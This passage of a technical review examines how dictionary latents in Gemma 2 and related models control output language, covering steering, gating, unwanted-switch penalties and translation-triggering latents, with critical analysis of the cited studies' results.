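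Belebele, the benchmark that Qian and Scherrer used, is well suited to measuring comprehension. It asks multiple-choice questions about passages in many languages, and the model can answer with a single letter instead of writing in the passage's language. If removing the French latents raised the loss on French by several nats but left accuracy on French passages unchanged, the model would still understand French. If accuracy fell, the experimenter could remove the latents only from the passage's tokens in one test, and only from the final token, where the model chooses its answer, in another. If accuracy fell in the passage-only test, with no similar fall on English passages, that would point to a loss of comprehension.

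## Controlling the output language with language latents

Removing a language latent's direction shows whether Gemma 2 relies on it, while adding the direction shows whether it is enough to make the model write in the latent's language. Controlling the output language this way could also be useful because multilingual models sometimes respond in a language the user didn't ask for.

### Three ways to steer

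Chou and colleagues raise a single latent at a single layer. They give the base model an English prompt, encode the residual stream at that layer, and increase the latent's activation by $\Delta_s$, its average difference between the target language and English. This is the same number they used to select the latent. They then decode the change and add it to the original vector, so the reconstruction error stays in place, and the later layers run as usual. Since the decoder is linear and only one latent changes, this amounts to adding a fixed vector:

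$$x' = x + \Delta_s d_s$$

Suppose a Chinese latent has an average activation of 60 on Chinese text and 2 on English text. The method adds 58, which raises the activation on a typical English token from 2 to 60. If steering continues once the model is writing Chinese, the activation on a typical Chinese token rises from 60 to 118, so the method can overshoot to about twice the normal level.

Deng and colleagues start from an ordinary steering vector. They average the residual stream at one layer over 100 FLORES sentences in the source language, and do the same for the target language. The steering vector $v$ runs from the source average to the target average, although their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order. The usual method adds this vector to every token. Theirs adds it only to tokens on which the source language's top two latents are active, and does so at three consecutive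 layers:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + v & \text{if the source language's latents are active on } x \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The latents determine which tokens receive the steering vector but are not used to build it. If the model is continuing a French text in Japanese, the French tokens receive the vector. Once the model is writing Japanese, the French latents should activate less and the steering should stop, which avoids the overshoot. The steering may not stop immediately, because language latents also respond to the preceding text.

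Andrylie and colleagues intervene on all of a language's latents at every layer, using the same fixed addition as in their suppression experiments but with a positive strength $\alpha$. They argue that this suits language latents because many of them are normally active together.

A little algebra relates the single latent to the ordinary steering vector. Each activation equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error $e$. Averaging over both languages and subtracting gives

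$$\bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{source}} = \sum_s \Delta_s d_s + (\bar e_{\text{target}} - \bar e_{\text{source}})$$

The left side is the ordinary steering vector. Chou and colleagues keep one term of the sum on the right and discard the rest, including anything the dictionary does not represent. Discarding these terms helps steering if they are mostly irrelevant differences between the two sets of text, but hurts it if they contain part of the language signal.

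### Steering Gemma 2 9B with one latent

Chou and colleagues tested their method on 500 unfinished English sentences, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", adapted from Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions. The model generated up to 50 tokens per prompt. They checked the output's language with fastText and measured its similarity in meaning to the prompt with LaBSE, assigning zero similarity to any output in the wrong language. As a baseline, they prompted the instruction-tuned 9B model with the same sentences, preceded by "Please generate in [Language]".

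| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the target language, steered | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| In the target language, prompted | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Average similarity, steered | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Average similarity, prompted | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |
| Similarity of correct-language outputs, steered | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
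| Similarity of correct-language outputs, prompted | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

(The text of the paper gives the Japanese baseline as 65%, which conflicts with its own table.)

The bottom two rows divide each average similarity by the share of outputs in the target language, which undoes the effect of the zeros. When prompting produced the right language, the text was much closer in meaning to the prompt than the steered text was, in all four languages. Chou and colleagues describe steering's similarity as competitive, and before this division it is much higher than the baseline's for Chinese, but the Chinese baseline is low only because most prompted outputs were in the wrong language.

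Part of that gap may come from the instruction-tuned model translating the unfinished sentence instead of continuing it, which would produce a very high similarity score. Chou and colleagues also argue that steering preserves meaning about as well as ordinary English generation, citing a similarity of 0.456 between two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt. But that figure compares two continuations with each other, while the steering scores compare a continuation with its prompt, so they aren't directly comparable.

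They chose the latents on separate text, the Tatoeba sentence pairs. But they then tested the top three latents at each of the 42 layers on the 500 prompts, which makes 126 candidates per language, and reported the highest score. They mention no held-out prompts for the final comparison. Choosing the highest score probably didn't inflate the language rates much. For a true rate of 90%, the result on 500 prompts has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so even if all 126 candidates were equally good, taking the best would add only about 3.5 points. Steering led by more than that in every language.

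The weak baseline matters much more. It uses a different model from the steered one and a single, oddly worded instruction. "Please generate in Chinese", followed by half an English sentence, leaves unclear whether the model should translate the sentence, finish it, or write about it. With a limit of about 50 tokens, a model that opens with an English preamble might never reach the Chinese. The 35.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Gemma 2 can write Chinese when clearly asked to. A fairer test would select the best of several explicit instructions on one set of prompts and report its results on another, and would select the latents the same way.

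Chou and colleagues also didn't test an ordinary steering vector or a random vector of the same length. Their experiment shows that one latent is enough to change the output language in most cases, but not that a latent works better than the full difference between the languages.

### How steered text goes wrong

The published examples come from the best latent for each language. Some are good, such as the Chinese continuation about artificial intelligence, which is fluent and on topic. Others are in the right language but still bad, for various reasons.

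Some outputs mix languages. A Japanese continuation about online education starts in English and then uses "It" and "They" as the subjects of otherwise Japanese sentences. A French one is ungrammatical because it runs the English words "should provide for" into a complete French clause. The output often changes language a few words late, as in a Spanish example that begins with "allowing students to access educational material" before switching to Spanish.

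Other outputs drift from the prompt. Asked to complete "Replication in experiments ensures", the Chinese-steered model wrote the answer options for a multiple-choice question, then started a new question about the parts of a wind farm. For "Inflation affects the society by", it wrote that inflation makes people lose trust in their government, and then that ventilation ducts lead them to move their trust from one government to another. The Chinese words for inflation and ventilation start with the same character, which may have caused the switch. The Japanese output for the same prompt turned into a dictionary entry for "influence".

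Repetition is the mildest fault in these samples. One Spanish text calls for opportunities that are "accesibles y accesibles", and a Japanese one lists four answer options about replication, the last two of them identical.

Steering doesn't cause all of these faults. The unsteered English continuation about inflation ends with a references heading and a web address, because a base model imitates documents of every kind. Comparing the rate of such faults with and without steering would show how many steering causes. FastText can't show this, since it would probably label all of the Chinese and Japanese examples as successes.

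Steering many latents at once makes the trade-off clearer. Andrylie and colleagues did this in Llama 3.2 1B, generating 100 texts per setting without a prompt. Stronger steering produced the target language more often but also more incoherent text. In one run, the unsteered model wrote an English request for Python code about nail care. With the German latents amplified, it wrote Python with a German sentence inside a print statement. With the Chinese latents amplified, it wrote an English request followed by Chinese text that repeated an instruction to use the methods of Python 3.5.

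Their scoring was lenient. GPT-4.1 counted a text as changed if it contained even one meaningful unit of a language other than English, so a single Spanish word in an English paragraph would pass. They rated coherence separately, so the results at least show where it suffered.

They did not run this generation test on Gemma 2, and the $\alpha$ of 0.3 to 0.5 used in the Llama examples probably doesn't carry over. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying the French latents with an $\alpha$ of only 0.1 ruined the model's predictions in several other languages.

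### Using latents as a gate

Deng and colleagues gave models text in one language and used a language identification model to measure how often the models continued it in another. They also measured cross-entropy loss on FLORES text in languages other than the original, to see how much the steering disturbed text it was not supposed to affect. The table gives the success rate followed by this loss.

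| Language | 2B, every token, one layer | 2B, gated, three layers | 9B, every token, one layer | 9B, gated, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92.1% / 4.7 | 95.8% / 4.2 | 82.2% / 4.1 | 96.2% / 3.4 |
| French | 92.6% / 4.5 | 96.7% / 4.2 | 85.3% / 4.0 | 94.6% / 2.9 |
| Portuguese | 84.2% / 4.7 | 84.4% / 4.4 | 76.4% / 4.1 | 86.1% / 3.2 |
| Japanese | 86.1% / 5.4 | 89.2% / 4.0 | 83.4% / 4.5 | 86.3% / 3.0 |
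| Korean | 95.2% / 5.3 | 95.4% / 4.4 | 93.0% / 4.6 | 93.6% / 4.3 |
| Thai | 85.7% / 5.3 | 90.7% / 5.0 | 88.7% / 4.6 | 85.6% / 4.9 |
| Vietnamese | 91.1% / 4.6 | 91.3% / 3.4 | 83.6% / 4.1 | 95.3% / 2.8 |
| Chinese | 84.7% / 5.2 | 71.9% / 4.3 | 79.5% / 4.4 | 77.0% / 3.2 |
| Arabic | 88.3% / 4.6 | 81.3% / 3.9 | 84.2% / 4.1 | 78.3% / 4.0 |

On the 2B model, gating raised the success rate in seven of nine languages but slightly lowered the average, from 88.9% to 88.5%. Three of the seven gains were only 0.2 points, while success fell by 12.8 points in Chinese and 7.0 in Arabic. On the 9B model, gating raised the success rate in six of nine languages and increased the average from 84.0% to 88.1%, mostly through large gains in Spanish, Vietnamese, Portuguese and French.

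The advantage is more consistent for the loss on other languages, which fell in every case except Thai on the 9B, by an average of about 0.7 nats in the 2B and 0.8 in the 9B. This is expected if the gate works, because the source latents are mostly inactive on text in a different language, so the model runs unchanged. The table doesn't include the loss without steering, so it doesn't show how much harm steering still does.

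The comparison also changes two things at once, the gate and the number of layers. Deng and colleagues left out the ungated vector at three layers because it had done badly on another task, in which they tried to make the model misidentify a text's language. On that task, adding layers improved the gated method but worsened the ungated one. Still, testing a gated vector at one layer would show how much of the difference in the table comes from the gate. Testing an ungated vector at lower strength would also be useful, since weaker steering might also reduce the harm to other languages.

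The losses on Chinese and Arabic could come from the gate missing tokens. If the top two latents for a source language are inactive on many of its tokens, those tokens never receive the vector. But this explanation is a guess, because the table gives only one language for each result and doesn't specify whether the model was switching from or to that language. Counting the source tokens that open the gate in each language would test it.

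### Comparison with simpler methods

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026) compared steering methods, though not on Gemma 2, using a common set of 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, machine-translated from English and corrected by native speakers. For each target language, the model received every question in every language, 2,240 prompts in total. FastText measured the share of answers in the target language, and a language model, Qwen 3 8B, judged whether each answer was relevant. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A method that gets the language right 98% of the time but has a relevance of 40% scores 57.

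The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Method | Average of 32 languages | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 84.5 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 49.8 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 52.7 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 83.8 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 76.6 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 48.6 | 92.3 | 35.5 | 8.4 |
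| Mean difference of dictionary latents | 42.3 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |

The mean-difference vector is the ordinary steering vector, added to every token at one layer. It had the highest average score of any method, ahead of two more elaborate statistical methods that averaged 23.6 and 15.1. The dictionary version scored half as much. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's reconstruction error or its training data may explain the gap. Their formula adds the reconstruction error back, so the error can't have damaged the activations directly. It can still affect the result by leaving part of the language difference out of the steering vector, as in the equation above.

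The dictionary result may not apply directly to Gemma 2. The method shifts all latents together, whereas Chou and colleagues raise one. It was also limited to the five layers of Llama that had dictionaries, and it did best at the deepest of these and the highest strength tried, so a wider search might find a better setting. The second model in the benchmark, Aya Expanse 8B, had no public dictionaries, so the poor result for dictionaries rests on one model. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, Wong and colleagues narrowly beat the methods based on parallel text by using a few filtered latents per language.

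The prompting scores also need to be read with care, because Gurgurov and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of the steering methods on the benchmark itself but tried only two wordings of the instruction. Giving the instruction in Japanese instead of English raised the Japanese score from 48.0 to 72.6, while giving it in Danish lowered the Danish score from 80.6 to 47.7. These differences support the suspicion that one awkward wording accounts for much of steering's lead on Gemma 2.

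Prompting worked better than the mean-difference vector in languages the model handles less well. At least one of the two instructions beat the vector in Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Swahili and Slovak, usually by a wide margin. In Maltese, the English instruction scored 68.7 and the vector 15.6. If the model represents Maltese badly, its average activation over Maltese text may be a poor guide to how it writes the language.

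Deng and colleagues' table comes closest to this comparison for Gemma 2. Their ungated vector, which needs no dictionary, succeeded in 76% to 95% of cases. This overlaps with the 85% to 98% that Chou and colleagues report for single latents, although the prompts and source languages differ. Running both methods on the same prompts, with strengths tuned separately for each, would show whether the dictionary adds anything.

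### Where in the model steering works

In Gemma 2 9B, Chou and colleagues got the best results for Spanish and French at layers 29 to 36. Results for Chinese and Japanese varied more but were good at similar depths, and early layers had little effect in any language. The scores rose sharply at layers 23 and 29.

To see what happens at those layers, they examined the attention heads, the parallel units in each attention part that bring in information from earlier tokens. They took the dot product of each head's output with the language latent's direction, using 50 sentences per language. At layer 29, head 12 contributed far more than any other head for all four languages, with values of 18.6 for Chinese and 20.8 for French, but only when the text and the latent were in the same language. Head 1 did the same at layer 23, while no head stood out at layer 30.

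These heads may carry the language of the earlier text to the current token. If so, they could also reinforce the steering, because after a few French words the context is French and the model would tend to continue in French anyway. Turning the steering off after ten tokens would show how much the later text depends on it. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a large dot product shows only that a head writes along the latent's direction. Removing head 12 and checking whether the model still writes in French would test whether the head matters.

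Qian and Scherrer provide an independent check on the layers. They copied vectors from successful translation prompts into failing ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the output switched to English at one layer, and the effect on content began one layer later. The switch to English also appeared in two other models. The table gives the layer where each effect began and its depth as a fraction of all layers.

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice among other languages |
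|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) |

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so layers 29 to 36 lie at depths of 0.69 to 0.86. This is close to the range of 0.71 to 0.88 at which the other models settle on a language other than English. The non-English column is the relevant one because Chou and colleagues steered towards languages other than English, and the agreement is encouraging.

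It is less exact than it appears, however, because the figures in that column come from two pairs of closely related languages, Nynorsk Norwegian with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma 3, copying the vector changed the output language in only 12% and 8% of cases for these pairs. For pairs with different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese, copying succeeded in up to 44% of cases, from around layers 22 to 24.

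Other results on Gemma 2 don't fit a single late stage for controlling the output language. In the Saarland group's translation test on the 9B model, steering with Gemma Scope latents gave the highest share of outputs in the intended language at layer 6, and the best translations at layer 14. Differences in steering strength may explain part of the conflict. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a weak mean-difference vector was enough at early layers of Llama, and a strong one ruined the text. At later layers, steering had to be stronger, and the text could withstand it. Chou and colleagues used one strength per latent, set by its average difference between languages. Their curve therefore shows which layers work at those strengths, and different strengths might have made earlier layers effective.

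Latents also almost completely failed to reproduce Gemma 3's switch to English. Copying or adding a full vector put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, but adding and removing sets of latents left the share at 0% to 5%. The 50 most relevant latents captured only about half of the English direction at layers 15 and 16, compared with about 80% at layer 13. The parts of the direction that a few latents leave out seem to matter a great deal here.

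This doesn't contradict the success of single latents in Gemma 2. Qian and Scherrer changed one vector, at the last token of the prompt, to switch the output to English at a middle layer. Chou and colleagues switched the output away from English, with the largest effects at much later layers. Adding one of Chou and colleagues' Chinese latents only at the last token of the prompt would show whether the token position or the direction of the switch explains the difference.

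### Preventing unwanted switches

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used language latents to reduce unwanted language switching in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3 models. In answers that should have contained no Chinese but did, the Chinese latent's pre-activation value rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one. Subtracting the latent's direction at the final layer, on the token just before the switch, made switching less frequent, and larger subtractions reduced it further. Subtracting an English latent's direction had little effect.

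The rise may not be a cause. At the final layer the model is about to output its next token, so a high score there may only reflect that a Chinese token is already the likely output. The subtraction is better evidence of a cause, but it had to be large, and Deng and colleagues worried that large changes would damage other abilities, so they moved the intervention into training.

During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss. For text in any language $j$ other than the unwanted one, the penalty is

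$$\sum_s \max(0,\ p_s(x) - a_j)$$

where $p_s(x)$ is the score of an unwanted-language latent before its threshold, and $a_j$ is its average score on text in language $j$. If the Chinese latent's score averages −3 on English text and reaches −1 on some English token, the penalty is 2. A penalty that started at zero would ignore that token. The starting point mattered in practice. In one setting on the 2B model, ordinary fine-tuning gave a Russian switching rate of 0.57%. Penalties starting at zero raised it to 0.90%, while those starting at the average lowered it to 0.22%.

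The table gives the percentage of Gemma 2 answers that contained the unwanted language after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples. One comparison method adds reinforcement learning that rewards words in the correct language. Another directly penalises the probability of tokens from the unwanted language.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Language reward | Token penalty | Latent penalty |
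|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 2B, Russian | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 2B, Korean | 3.45 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| 9B, Chinese | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 9B, Russian | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 9B, Korean | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The latent penalty did best in every row, and again in all six Gemma 2 comparisons with a smaller training set. Across all twelve comparisons, it cut switching by 43% to 94%. It clearly beat the token penalty, which is the important comparison because it uses the same idea without a dictionary. The test counts characters in the output, so the result would hold even if the latents changed meaning during training.

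In absolute terms, most of the gains are small. On the 9B model, about four fewer answers in a thousand contained stray Chinese. The lowest rates depend on so few answers that their percentage reductions are unreliable. The test detects languages by script, so it catches a single stray Chinese character but can't detect unwanted French in a Spanish answer.

Other abilities changed little. After training to discourage Chinese output on the smaller data set, Gemma 2's scores on seven benchmarks were between 2.3 points lower and 2.5 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The 9B model's largest loss was 1.2 BLEU points in translation. Penalising several latents at several layers worked better than penalising one, which is consistent with the language signal being spread across layers.

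*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a case in which a Qwen 3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by activation turned up one for Chinese, and suppressing it during generation gave an answer entirely in English. A single example can't establish how often this works, but it shows that language latents can help diagnose what went wrong in a particular answer, which a mean-difference vector doesn't do as directly.

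## Testing whether a shared latent does the same work in every language

Some latents are active on the same content in many languages. For example, a latent for plural nouns might be active on "houses", "maisons" and "Häuser". To test whether it also has the same effect in each language, one has to change its activation while the model runs on text in each language and compare the results.

### Shared latents by layer

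Andrylie and colleagues counted shared latents by layer in Llama 3.2 1B. Latents active in 9 to 15 of the 15 languages they studied are most common in the early to middle layers. Latents active in 2 to 8 languages are most common in the middle to late layers, which also contain most of the language-specific latents. This fits their view that the model processes text in a shared form before turning it back into a particular language.

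They did not publish the same count for Gemma 2. Sin and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They found that the 2B model's residual-stream vectors for a phrase and its translation were less similar in the first and last layers than in the layers between. This is the expected pattern, but they did not compare unrelated phrases. Residual-stream vectors often share a large component regardless of the text, so unrelated phrases might also have high cosine similarity.

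Suppressing the latents shared by all 15 languages in the Llama model raised the loss more in some languages than in others. At the strongest setting, the loss rose by 0.09 nats per token in English and 0.10 in French, but by 0.22 in Chinese and 0.23 in Turkish and Bulgarian. These figures are converted from the perplexities reported by Andrylie and colleagues, who described the effect on perplexity as even. The model may rely on these latents more in some languages than in others, or it may have fewer alternatives to them in languages it handles less well.

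### A neutral core or an English one

A rival view is that the shared part of the model leans towards English. The evidence includes the English-like predictions that Wendler and colleagues reported in the middle layers of Llama 2 (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) and the English default that Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma 3.

Their copying experiments also show that the model can use content from one language in a task that started in another. In some of them, the successful and failing runs had the same target language, such as translations from Hindi and from Kashmiri into English. Copying the layer 17 vector from the successful run into the failing one raised chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 1.8 points, while copying the vector from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. Something specific to the sentence must therefore have carried over from Hindi to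 Kashmiri. But when both runs translate into English, the copied content could already be in an English-like form.

The two views are compatible. A latent for grammatical gender could be active in every language that has gender and still represent it in a way that suits some languages better than others. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that the model's internal common language may consist of concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts are probably biased towards the way English handles them.

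Their evidence comes from Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model designed for 23 languages, not from Gemma 2. They trained their own dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 16. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each latent affected the probe and kept the 32 most influential.

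The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either. For two lists of 32, a 50% overlap means about 21 shared latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, even though Llama's training data is mostly English.

Removing every latent on at least two languages' lists reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%, so a small number of latents contained most of the information the probes used. However, the probes are not part of the language model, which might not use the information they detect.

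Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single latents during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting one latent to a multiple of its highest recorded activation often changed the intended grammatical property, such as present tense to past, and rarely changed others. For some concepts, one latent was not enough. They chose the latents by hand and had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language, so the same change to a latent doesn't have the same effect in every language. Some latents with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

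### Latents that start a translation

The most demanding test on Gemma 2 concerns translation. When asked to translate a passage, the instruction-tuned 2B model often comments on it or replies to it instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for latents that make the model start translating. Their search has three stages:

1. They ran 98 English-to-Chinese prompts through the model and kept the latents that were active in at least 60% of them at any of three positions: the end of the source text, the name of the target language, or the end of the prompt. This gave 1,004 candidates.
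2. For each candidate, they forced the activation to a high value and recorded the change in the dictionary's reconstruction.
3. They kept the candidates whose changes pointed in almost the same direction, requiring a single direction to account for more than 95% of the variance. This left 45.

They then doubled the activation of two of these latents, one at a time, on sentences they had not used in the search. The table shows the results for latent 2291 at layer 12. "Failures" are outputs that a language model judged unfaithful, including text in the wrong language, refusals and unrelated text.

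| English to | COMET, before | COMET, after | Failures, before | Failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6 | 78.0 | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Japanese | 44.8 | 47.6 | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Russian | 54.4 | 55.6 | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Arabic | 40.5 | 42.0 | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The other latent, number 3517 at layer 13, had similar effects. Although the search used only Chinese, both latents reduced failures in all four languages. Failures fell by more in Arabic than in Chinese, but COMET rose by much less. One explanation is that the latent gets the model to attempt a translation without making it better at Arabic. Doubling a latent also made the model more likely to open with a label such as "Translation:". The share of Arabic outputs that opened this way rose from 46% to 77%.

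The consistency filter in the third stage is less informative than it seems. Because the decoder is linear, raising a latent always changes the reconstruction along that latent's decoder direction, whatever the prompt. Every latent would therefore get a perfect score if its changes were compared only with each other. Wu and colleagues instead seem to have compared the candidates within each layer, which tests whether their directions are alike but not whether they relate to translation. The interventions are better evidence, because removing the high-scoring latents at layer 25 raised the failure rate by 48 points, while removing low-scoring ones had little effect.

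All of these tests used English instructions and English source text, so a latent that responds to translation requests in English would pass them even if it did not respond to such requests in Japanese.

### Twenty-two candidates and one that works

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings to find out which latents work without English. They used the same 2B model, Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, and Wu and colleagues' code and thresholds.

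| Translation | Language of the instruction | Latents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 |

Twenty-two latents passed in all four. Nguyen and colleagues then doubled or removed each one at the last token of the prompt and measured the change in the COMET score on 862 other examples. A latent that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed.

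Only latent 5717 at layer 10 did so in all four settings. The table compares it with three of the other 21 latents. Each cell gives the change in COMET when the latent is doubled, followed by the change when it is removed.

| Layer and latent | English to Chinese, English instruction | Chinese to English, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, English instruction |
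|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5717 | +4.61 / −5.85 | +2.33 / −0.49 | +5.22 / −3.96 | +3.66 / −4.79 |
| 11, 3151 | −1.96 / +1.01 | −0.18 / +0.19 | −1.60 / +1.00 | −0.09 / +0.24 |
| 24, 8119 | +1.80 / −3.07 | −1.13 / +0.84 | +1.01 / −1.89 | +0.91 / −1.44 |
| 25, 14186 | +1.67 / −9.12 | −5.73 / +1.61 | −3.62 / −5.72 | −1.28 / −7.59 |

Eighteen of the other latents are at layers 0 to 18, and none of them changed COMET by as much as two points in any setting. Two of them, including latent 3151 at layer 11, slightly hindered translation in all four settings. These two may have a consistent function across languages, but that function isn't to start a translation.

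The remaining three, at layers 24 and 25, have large effects that depend on the target language. Removing any of them made translations into Chinese and Japanese worse but translations into English slightly better. They may help the model write in languages other than English, which would explain why removing them does no harm when the target is English. All three were active in every setting and passed every filter, so looking only at activations would not have revealed this difference.

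The two latents that Wu and colleagues tested most closely were not among the 42 that passed in the original English-to-Chinese setting. This may be because the latent numbers refer to different dictionaries. Wu and colleagues describe their dictionaries as trained on the residual stream, but also say they analysed activations in the MLP layers, and latent 2291 in an MLP dictionary would be a different latent from 2291 in a residual-stream dictionary. It is still unknown whether their two latents work without English.

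### One latent in 23 settings

Nguyen and colleagues next tested latent 5717 in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, drawn from English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling the latent raised COMET by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and removing it lowered COMET by 0.49 to 8.93 points. All of these changes were statistically significant.

The direction of the effect was the same everywhere, but its size was not. Grouping the settings by the role of English gives these averages:

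| Role of English | Settings | Change when doubled | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| source language | 11 | +3.5 | −5.4 |
| neither source nor target | 8 | +2.8 | −2.9 |
| target language | 4 | +1.6 | −1.1 |

The effect also depends on the language of the instruction. For English-to-Chinese translation, doubling the latent added 4.6 points when the instruction was in English, 3.7 in Chinese and 3.6 in Vietnamese, but only 1.7 in Russian and 1.6 in Japanese.

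These differences don't show that the latent has a different function in Russian or Japanese, because doubling adds more when the latent is already more active. If its activation is 40 after an English instruction and 15 after a Japanese one, doubling adds 40 in the first case and 15 in the second. Adding the same fixed amount in every setting would show whether the model responds less strongly to the latent after a Japanese instruction, or whether the instruction just activates it less.

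Measured by chrF++, removing the latent still lowered the score in all 23 settings, but doubling it raised the score in only 22. The exception was Japanese-to-Chinese translation with a Japanese instruction, which also had the smallest COMET gain. Several other gains were below 0.2 points, so the evidence that doubling helps everywhere is weaker than the evidence that removal hurts everywhere.

### What latent 5717 does

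Nguyen and colleagues ran fastText on the outputs to see whether the latent affects the decision to translate. They counted an output as a non-translation if it was empty, was not in the target language, or was classified with low confidence.

| Setting | Unchanged | Doubled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English instruction | 35.6% | 21.9% | 52.9% |
| Chinese to English, Chinese instruction | 15.8% | 11.8% | 17.2% |
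| Chinese to Japanese, English instruction | 25.1% | 17.1% | 40.4% |
| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instruction | 36.0% | 24.9% | 47.9% |

In one example, the unchanged model introduced a news passage in English before translating it into Chinese. Doubling the latent shortened the introduction to a few words, and removing the latent led the model to write a one-sentence English summary instead of a translation.

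When the latent is removed, the two measures change nearly in proportion. In each of the four settings, COMET fell by 0.31 to 0.35 points for every extra percentage point of non-translations. This would be expected if removal mainly stops the model from translating and each failure lowers COMET by about the same amount in every setting. It would also explain why removal did so little harm to Chinese-to-English translation, where it caused few extra failures.

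For doubling, the ratio varies more, from 0.34 to 0.60, so doubling may also improve outputs that fastText already accepted. Some of that improvement could come from shorter introductions, because the model could write at most 128 tokens and a long introduction would cut off the end of the translation. When the target is English, fastText can't detect that the model wrote an English comment instead of a translation, so the low failure rates for Chinese to English may be underestimates.

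### Controls and limits

The 21 other recurring latents are a good control because they passed the same filters. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether requiring a latent to pass in all four settings had excluded a better one. They doubled the 20 latents that had passed in the original English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four. The best of these raised COMET by 0.65 points in that setting, compared with 4.61 for latent 5717.

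The result doesn't depend on doubling the activation specifically. In the four search settings, the gains usually peaked at a multiplier of two or three, then levelled off or reversed.

As a further control, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the latent improves the model's work in other languages generally. They doubled it while the model summarised news articles in four languages and picked out names in five, with 100 examples per language and task. The changes were small and went in both directions. But the model was so poor at these tasks that the test could hardly have revealed harm. Its summaries scored between 0.007 and 0.131 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the Vietnamese score was above 0.04. Some common ROUGE software ignores non-Latin letters, which could explain this pattern. The control would be more convincing on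 tasks that Gemma 2 does well, with a metric that works in every script.

In Gemma 3 4B, the same procedure also found 22 recurring latents and one with a clear effect, latent 2456 at layer 20. Doubling it raised COMET in 22 of the 23 settings, and removing it lowered COMET in 22. Six others had the expected effect, though smaller, in all four search settings, so several latents may share the function in that model.

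Nguyen and colleagues changed only one latent at a time, so the other 21 in Gemma 2 might still matter as a group if some of them are redundant.

The search also used only three languages, and Chinese was the source or the target in all four settings. A latent that responds to Chinese text could therefore have recurred in all four without being shared more widely. Latent 5717 is shared more widely, since it also works for pairs such as English and Arabic. For the other 21, recurrence in all four settings is weaker evidence of sharing across languages than it seems. None of the six languages in the wider test is low-resource, so it is unknown whether latent 5717 works in languages such as Swahili or Marathi.

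### Borrowing latents from English to improve reasoning

If a model has a shared mechanism but activates it too weakly in some languages, strengthening its latents should help. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and the layer 20 dictionary with 16,384 latents. They aimed to improve the model's reasoning in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili, using latents from its successful reasoning in English or Spanish.

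For English and Korean, they began with the problems the model solved in English but not in Korean. At each token of the model's written reasoning, they recorded the most active latent. They kept latents that were the most active at some point in the English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones. They then ranked these latents by how many English solutions each appeared in, and discarded the top half as probably too general, along with the bottom tenth.

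While the model reasoned in Korean, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream at every generated token:

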